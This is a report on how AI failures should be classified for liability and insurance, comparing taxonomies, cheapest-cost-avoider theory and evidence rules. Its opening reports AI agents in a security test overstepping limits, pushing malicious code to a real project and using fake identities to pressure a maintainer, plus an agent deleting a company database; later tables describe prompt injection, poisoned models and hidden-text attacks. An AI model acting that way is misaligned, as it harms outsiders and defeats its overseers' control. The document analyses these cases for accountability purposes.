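In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well several models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. During the test, agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an unrelated open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

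In its *Incident Report* (2026), UK AISI accepts part of the blame. It says it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, as was its usual practice. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI also writes that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved, and a claimant's lawyer would cite that admission.

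Some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs (3%), according to AISI's figures. The numbers are small, but the gap suggests that the choice of model mattered as well as the test. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

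AISI and Anthropic have each acknowledged a failure of their own, so the labels cause less dispute here than they did between OpenAI and the New York Times. But suppose the maintainer had accepted the code and it had cost the project's users $1m.

| Label | Argument for it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The users would see malicious code and a false identity, as in any other attack | The users' cyber insurers, which could then pursue AISI or Anthropic |
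| Malfunction or defect | The model should have refused, whatever the test allowed | Anthropic |
| The tester's carelessness | AISI controlled the internet access, the safeguards and the monitoring | AISI |

"Attack" is a reasonable label for the victims' insurance purposes, because their policies are meant to cover what happens to their systems, and the victims could hardly know whether a person was carrying it out. But it is a poor label for deciding fault, because nobody at AISI or Anthropic wanted the code to reach a real project. "Misuse" is no better, since AISI had permission to switch off the safeguards.

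There may be no one to punish under criminal law. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, writing about a separate break-in by OpenAI's agents, sees a possible gap in Britain's 1990 computer misuse law, which was written before AI agents could break into systems without a person directing them. A victim could still sue for damages, because negligence doesn't require intent.

AISI should pay most of the $1m, because it could have prevented the harm whatever the model did. AISI seems to accept this principle. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Anthropic should pay a share if the same weakness could appear outside a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often continued in situations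 where, when asked separately, it said that continuing would harm real people. Most of the other models tested did the same.

That finding is also a reason to be careful with what Crane calls his agent's "confession", a written list of the rules it had broken. If what a model says about an action can differ so much from what it does, its later explanation is weak evidence of the cause. Railway's record of the request and the token is better evidence.

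### Is an agent like a rogue employee?

Insurers already deal with harm from inside a company, because employees steal, leak and make mistakes. Reuters cites data theft by an employee as a standard example of what cyber policies cover. These policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder itself, but many still cover harm when a junior employee acts without senior managers' knowledge.

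A policyholder might therefore ask its insurer to treat an agent the same way, but the comparison works only for some losses.

| What went wrong | If an employee did it | If an AI agent did it |
|---|---|---|
| Took data beyond what the job required | Cyber cover usually applies | Disputed if the agent's access was valid |
| Stole money | Crime cover for employee theft | Probably no cover: standard forms define an employee as a natural person |
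| Deleted data by mistake | Covered by cyber policies that include staff errors | Covered if the insurer accepts it as an error by the staff who ran the agent |
| Harmed a customer while doing the job | The employer is liable, and its liability insurer may pay | The same, unless the policy excludes AI |

In the third row, PocketOS would do better to describe the agent as a tool than as an employee. A worker who deletes a database by running a badly chosen command has made a staff error, and a worker who starts an agent that chooses such a command arguably has too. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant would give that argument some support.

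The word "rogue" is misleading in one respect, because an AI agent normally has no personal motives. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v. Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable when an auditor published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal grudge and not his employer's business. By contrast, AISI concluded that its agents were trying to complete their assigned task, and the PocketOS agent was trying to fix a problem in its work. A deployer would therefore find it harder than Morrisons did to argue that the harm was unrelated to its business.

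After paying for an employee's theft, an insurer can sue the employee, who has often spent the money. If an AI agent caused the loss, the insurer can't sue the agent but can pursue the companies that built and hosted it, up to any liability cap in the deployer's contracts.

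## Which taxonomy would best serve accountability?

Somebody usually has to classify an AI failure within days, before anyone is sure of the cause, and that person often works for a firm that may have to pay. A taxonomy that helps put the cost on whoever is responsible has to work under those conditions, so it should pass five tests:

1. People can apply it to the facts they have within days of the incident.
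2. Independent classifiers usually choose the same category.
3. Nobody with money at stake controls the choice.
4. It keeps what caused the event apart from who was at fault.
5. It gives the same answer whoever the attacker was.

A taxonomy should classify failures quickly because deadlines such as the GDPR's 72 hours for reporting a data breach are short. Identifying the attacker can take much longer, since the American and British governments took more than seven months to blame Russia for NotPetya. The attacker's identity should affect the attacker's punishment, but it doesn't change whether a hospital left a safeguard off.

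A scheme could pass all five tests and still send the bill to the wrong party, so it also has to produce sensible results.

### Four ways to sort failures

An insurer, regulator or court could sort failures by intent (attack or accident), by the harm they did, or by who had control when the failure happened. It could also avoid most of the sorting by making one party strictly liable, whether or not that party was careless. The scores below are based on judgement.

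| Basis | Early facts | Agreement | Free of interested parties | Cause apart from fault | Same for any attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Poor | Poor | Poor | Partial | Fails |
| Harm | Good | Partial | Partial | Good | Good |
| Control | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Good |
| Strict liability | Good | Good, once the law names the payer | Good | Good | Good |

Sorting failures by intent serves accountability worst. The hospital's leak could look like a malfunction at first, and a poisoned model can behave normally for months before anyone suspects an attacker. Coders' disagreements over improper and malicious use are another weakness of this approach.

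There is still a good economic reason to care about intent. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a maker can guard against users' mistakes with one design change, which spares every user from having to be constantly careful. Malice is harder to design against because an adversary can adapt. This is a sound reason to make attackers pay when they can be caught. It is less useful for deciding how a hospital and a developer should divide the loss when the attacker has vanished, and a developer that runs its own model can adapt too.

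Harm is easier to see early, and it should determine how much victims receive, but not who pays. Some harms are hard to price, though. Ifeoma Ajunwa, reviewing work on AI liability for the legal journal Jotwell in 2025, warns that tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) compensates only harm that a claimant can quantify, so damage to reputation may go uncompensated.

A taxonomy based on control comes closer to how people judge responsibility. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in written cases involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants answered yes or no to whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it, then divided the fault by percentage. Among parties judged to have contributed, one with more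 of the duty and ability to prevent harm received at least as much fault as one with less in 84% of comparisons, against about 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. But parties for whom participants gave identical answers received shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. Facts about control therefore help show who should bear more of a loss, but not how much more.

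The phrase "point of failure" is the weak part of this approach. In the PocketOS case, the agent chose the command, the token permitted it, and Railway's interface carried it out at once. Choosing one of these as the point of failure nearly decides who pays. An assessment of control is more useful if it lists every safeguard that could have stopped the loss.

Strict liability scores best because it leaves courts with less to decide. *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of work by the economist Mario Rizzo, notes that courts need not determine what was foreseeable or who could have avoided the accident more cheaply. Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity a firm carries on, as Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose a chatbot feature earns its developer $50,000 a year but causes $80,000 of harm a year even after every reasonable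 precaution. A developer liable only for carelessness would owe nothing and keep the feature running, whereas under strict liability it would lose $30,000 a year and have to improve the feature or withdraw it. Withdrawal would be the wrong result, however, if the feature were worth another $100,000 a year to patients who do not pay for it.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes liability rules borrowed from nuclear power. Developers of the most advanced models would be solely and strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", up to a cap. The cap and the single defendant are meant to keep the risk insurable. The proposal suits disasters better than ordinary leaks, where it would make the developer pay for a hospital's decision to connect every patient's record to a chatbot. Even for disasters, somebody would have to decide which events were critical. If the loss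 were $5bn and the cap $1bn, victims would be $4bn short, although without a cap the developer might go bankrupt and leave them no better off.

Other proposals would extend the malfunction doctrine. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* objects that the Restatement (Third) defines a malfunction as a departure from the maker's intended design, which fits physical goods better than software. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to bring a similar doctrine into negligence law. He would also allow claims for purely financial loss when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong, which might have helped PocketOS.

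Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), doubt that any single rule will work. They expect negligence, product liability, strict liability and new statutes to suit different uses of AI. If they are right, courts and insurers will need facts they can use under several rules, and strict liability alone would give them few such facts.

### The party that can avoid a loss most cheaply

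Strict liability also leaves open who should be strictly liable. The best-known answer comes from the American law professor Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, usually by charging the "cheapest cost avoider". *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) turned this into a test. As Pardolesi and Tassone quote it in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, a court should ask who was "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis" and to act on the result. The court need not decide whether anyone ought to have prevented the accident.

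Suppose a leak like the hospital's would cost $3m and has a 2% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $60,000 a year. The hospital could prevent the leak by limiting the chatbot to the logged-in patient's record. The developer could add a filter that would stop half of such attacks for $500,000 a year, spread over 40 hospitals.

| Precaution | Yearly cost per hospital | Expected loss avoided | Net saving |
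|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital limits access | $20,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Developer adds a filter | $12,500 | $30,000 | $17,500 |

Under the usual economic account of negligence, from the American judge Learned Hand, a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the loss it would be expected to prevent. Both the developer and the hospital could fail that test. Under Calabresi's test, the hospital is the cheapest cost avoider, because its precaution is better value even though it costs more. If the hospital had instead bought a finished assistant with no such setting, and could avoid a leak only by giving up the assistant at a cost of $100,000 a year, the developer would be the cheapest cost avoider.

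A Venice court used this reasoning in 2003, after a schoolgirl fell against the glass wall of a gym. Pardolesi and Tassone report that the judge placed the cost on the party best able to control the risk, and thought the later switch to unbreakable glass showed that the accident had been foreseeable. American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of carelessness, because that could discourage people from making repairs. Railway's decision after the PocketOS incident to delay deletions would therefore be weaker evidence in an American court.

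*AI and the law* (2024) adds that litigation may correct a bad liability rule. If the law charges a party whose precautions are expensive, that party has more to gain from challenging the rule than the other has from defending it. This is less reassuring with AI because a large developer may face thousands of similar claims, which gives it good reason to outspend a single hospital regardless of which of them could take precautions more cheaply.

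The most practical objection from Calabresi's critics is that judges can apply his test and disagree. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) describes *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the Supreme Court considered whether companies that made equipment such as turbines had to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. The majority thought the equipment makers were often better placed to warn, while the dissent used the same theory and chose the makers of the parts. Sharkey considers the framework well established, though open to dispute in its application, and values it because a court need not explain why a model produced an output. That is an advantage, but a test that divided the Supreme Court six to three would not reliably lead two claims handlers to the same answer.

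*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) shows that the least-cost avoider test can weaken the incentives it is meant to create. If either party could prevent an accident and neither knows the other's costs, each can hope that the other will be held liable. Each party's precautions also protect the other, so both spend too little on them. Fines for breaking a safety rule avoid this problem because they apply even when no accident happens, though the paper assumes an ideal regulator. The criticism is weaker for a developer and a hospital, which can divide responsibilities by contract, than for a developer and a stranger injured by its model.

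Guttel (2007), in *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions*, describes how a party can also exploit the usual rules by investing in precautions to shift liability to somebody else. An AI developer might offer a safety filter that is off by default and awkward to use. A customer who left it off would then look like the party that could easily have avoided the loss. A court should therefore ask who could have turned the filter on for everyone.

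Richard Posner, another judge and a founder of the economic study of law, says in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005) that Calabresi condemned the fault system without studying how it worked, and offered no replacement. Later research suggests that liability for negligence reduces accidents. Posner still considers the search for the cheapest cost avoider a useful place to start.

The deepest objection to the cheapest cost avoider test is moral. Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, argues that Calabresi replaced the question of whether one person should compensate another with the question of what society should do about accidents. Suppose a patient could have kept a letter out of the hospital's training data by ticking a box on a form. The patient might be the cheapest cost avoider, because ticking the box takes almost no effort, yet most people would say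 that the hospital had wronged the patient. Ajunwa quotes a related point, which Calabresi helped to make, that a society's values determine what counts as cheap. The test works best for choosing among the firms that built and ran the system, not as a reason to leave the loss with the patient or any other victim.

### A record with separate fields

None of the four approaches gives an investigator everything a court or insurer needs. This report proposes replacing the single label with a record of seven kinds of entry. The record is a new synthesis, not an established standard. It borrows the marking of uncertain causes from Pittaras and McGregor and the attention to access and safeguards from Bieringer and colleagues.

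- **Effect:** what the system did, in plain words and without a cause.
- **Route:** what led the system to do it, and how that material reached the system.
- **Permission:** what the system and each person involved were allowed to do, and who had allowed it.
- **Safeguards:** each measure that could have stopped the event, who controlled it, and whether it was working.
- **Foreseeability:** which warnings existed, who had received them, and when.
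- **Harm:** who lost what, with the number of people and the amount.
- **Confidence:** whether each entry is confirmed (C), likely (L) or unknown (U).

The table shows how an investigator might complete the record a week after each of four hypothetical incidents.

| Field | Hospital chatbot tricked by a message | Model recites a discharge letter | Poisoned model leaks records | Hidden text deceives a purchasing agent |
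|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Gave patients' records to an outsider (C) | Showed a patient someone else's letter (C) | Sent patients' records to an outside address (C) | Paid $400,000 to a new account (C) |
| Route | Instructions in the outsider's message (C) | Ordinary question (C); letter in the training data (C) | Odd phrase in a document (C); planted training data (L) | Hidden text about new bank details (C) |
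| Permission | Chatbot could read all records; outsider could read none (C) | Hospital could hold the letter (C); right to train on it (U) | Model could read records and send data out (C); access of whoever planted the data (U) | Agent could pay new accounts without approval (C) |
| Safeguards | Limit on records: hospital, not set (C). Resistance to hidden instructions: developer, failed (C) | Removing names and testing for memorization: hospital, not done (C) | Filtering training data: developer, result (U). Blocking unknown addresses: hospital, not set (C) | Call to the supplier's known number: hospital, not required (C). Resistance to hidden instructions: vendor, failed (C) |
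| Foreseeability | Public warnings before launch (C); hospital had read them (U) | Public research before training (C) | Public research before training (C); developer had noticed odd pages (U) | Public warnings before launch (C); vendor advised approval of payments (L) |
| Harm | Patients' privacy (C); $3m to the hospital (L) | One patient's privacy (C); other letters (U) | Patients' privacy (C); $3m to the hospital (L); other customers (U) | $400,000 to the hospital (C) |

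The tricked chatbot and the poisoned model lose the same kind of records, and both cases could fairly be called a "data breach", but their entries on safeguards differ. In the chatbot case, the hospital controlled a cheap limit that would have prevented the loss, so it should probably bear most of the cost after the patients are compensated. In the poisoned model case, the hospital could have blocked unknown addresses, but only the developer knows how it filtered the training data, so the cost can't be divided until that evidence is available. In the other two cases, the hospital controlled the most effective safeguards and should bear most of the loss.

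The record lists a person or firm beside each safeguard, never the AI itself. This matters because fault assigned to an AI can shift to the victim or the user, as Nguyen and colleagues found. Of the 190 participants in this part of their analysis, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told participants that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed it. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on some of its share. After allowing for simple rescaling, the researchers still found this in 27%.

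One participant assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, the shares became 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. On a $100,000 loss, the victim's award would fall from $90,000 to $75,000. The deployer's share also fell, even though the software was its own. The participants were online volunteers who read short descriptions and did not discuss them, so real juries may behave differently. Still, a form that offered "the AI" as an answer would encourage the same mistake.

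The record works well before all the facts are known, because an investigator can leave an entry unknown and fill it in later. It also doesn't depend on who the attacker is, so a spy and a teenager who sent the chatbot the same message would produce the same entries. The attacker's identity would matter only to the police, anyone suing the attacker, and an insurer whose policy excludes acts of war.

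Keeping cause separate from fault takes more discipline. Foreseeability is close to a judgement of blame, so on that point the record should list only dated warnings and who received them, and a judge should decide what a careful firm would have done. Nobody has tested the record, so it is uncertain whether people filling it in would agree. People fill in long forms less consistently than short ones, but if they disagreed about the route, at least the entries for harm and permission would be unaffected.

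### Who holds the evidence

The firm that controls a safeguard usually holds the evidence of whether it worked, and it often has a stake in how the failure is classified.

| Party | Evidence it usually holds | Name that tends to suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, test results, model versions and, if it hosts the model, server logs | Misuse or attack |
| Deployer | Settings, permissions, approvals and its own conversation logs | "Security failure" to its insurer; "defect" to the developer |
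| Victim | Screenshots, letters and medical or bank records | Defect or breach |
| Insurer | The application form, the policy and the claim file | Whatever falls under an exclusion or a low limit |

Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single organization can see every sign of an incident. An investigator needs technical records, such as users' requests, an agent's actions and changes to its permissions. Organizational records also matter, including who approved a design and which risks they accepted. Sidhu and colleagues also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A developer whose monitors raised no alarm has therefore not shown that nothing went wrong.

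Lawsuits can uncover some of this evidence. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI with medicines, where new dangers emerge after a drug goes on sale and the threat of lawsuits gives its maker a reason to keep testing and disclose what it finds. She argues that product liability could do the same for AI until regulators know enough to write detailed rules. But a patient with a small claim may not be able to afford the legal work needed to obtain documents.

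Presumptions make concealment less profitable. The clearest example is the EU's new directive, under which courts presume a defect when a defendant withholds relevant evidence. Suppose a developer faces ten claims of $1m each and knows that its logs would prove six of them.

| What the developer does | Pays without a presumption | Pays with a presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps and discloses the logs | $6m | $6m |
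| Has no logs to disclose | $0 | $10m |

Without a presumption, the developer saves $6m by keeping no logs. With one, it saves $4m by keeping them. (The example assumes that claimants can prove nothing without the logs, and that the presumption applies to logs the developer never kept, which goes further than the directive's rule on withheld evidence.)

If a firm controlled a safeguard and cannot show whether it was working, a court or insurer could presume it was not working until the firm proved otherwise. The burden of proof should fall on whoever could have kept the log. In an attack like ShadowLeak, where the data left from the vendor's servers, it would be unfair to hold missing log entries against a hospital using the vendor's service.

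Keeping logs also creates risks, because conversations with a hospital's chatbot are sensitive and a large store of them could be stolen. Sidhu and colleagues note that removing names does not fully solve this, since researchers have shown how to identify people in data that seemed anonymous. How long to keep the logs is also a compromise. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems, which would be too short for a model whose poisoning stays dormant for a year.

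Who keeps the record also matters. Bieringer and colleagues recommend a governing body like the authorities that assign numbers to software vulnerabilities. But some of those authorities are software vendors, such as Microsoft, which numbers the flaws in its own products. It would be better to let each party complete the entries it has evidence for, show conflicting answers side by side, and make an independent body responsible for the final copy.

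### Objections

A judge deciding whether a $500,000 sublimit applies will interpret the words "AI event" in the policy, and no incident record, under any taxonomy, can change what they mean. The record would give the judge facts to apply the words to, and insurers could draft policies around its fields. A clause covering "disclosure of protected data by the insured's systems, whatever the route" would depend only on the effect, leaving little room to argue over whether anyone had hacked a chatbot.

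A good record can also hurt the firm that writes it. An insurer can more easily apply an exclusion for losses "arising out of" generative AI when the policyholder has documented each step the AI took. Companies often ask lawyers to direct an investigation to keep the findings confidential, and some would write as little as possible. Presumptions would reduce the temptation to do so but not remove it, which is a reason to limit the record to facts and keep opinions about blame in a separate document.

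A record with more fields also costs more to complete. If the full record takes 30 hours at $150 an hour, it costs $4,500. That is 0.15% of the hospital's $3m loss but several times what Air Canada owed Jake Moffatt. Small claims need a shorter version that lists the effect, the harm and the safeguards. Insurers could require the full record for claims above a fixed sum, such as $100,000.

The hardest objection is that control is often shared. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa limit the idea of a least-cost avoider to cases in which one party's precaution makes the other's unnecessary. Many AI safeguards work only in combination. A developer's warning about doses is useless if the hospital hides it, and the hospital cannot display a warning it never received. In such cases the loss should be divided, and a jury can base each party's percentage on the list of safeguards. Colorado has taken this approach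 in a 2026 law on automated decisions, which, according to Nguyen and colleagues, divides responsibility for certain kinds of discrimination between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

Dividing the fault should not reduce what the victim collects. Suppose a patient wins $1m, the jury splits the fault equally between the hospital and the developer, and the developer is bankrupt. If each owes only its own share, the patient collects $500,000 from the hospital and whatever the bankruptcy pays. Under joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole award from any defendant at fault, the hospital pays $1m and then has to pursue the developer for its half. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this rule for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Participants in their experiment who learned about this rule or similar ones rarely changed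 their verdicts enough to alter who was liable in full. The rule is harsh on a hospital that was only half to blame, but the hospital chose the developer and could have asked whether it was insured, and the patient could do neither.
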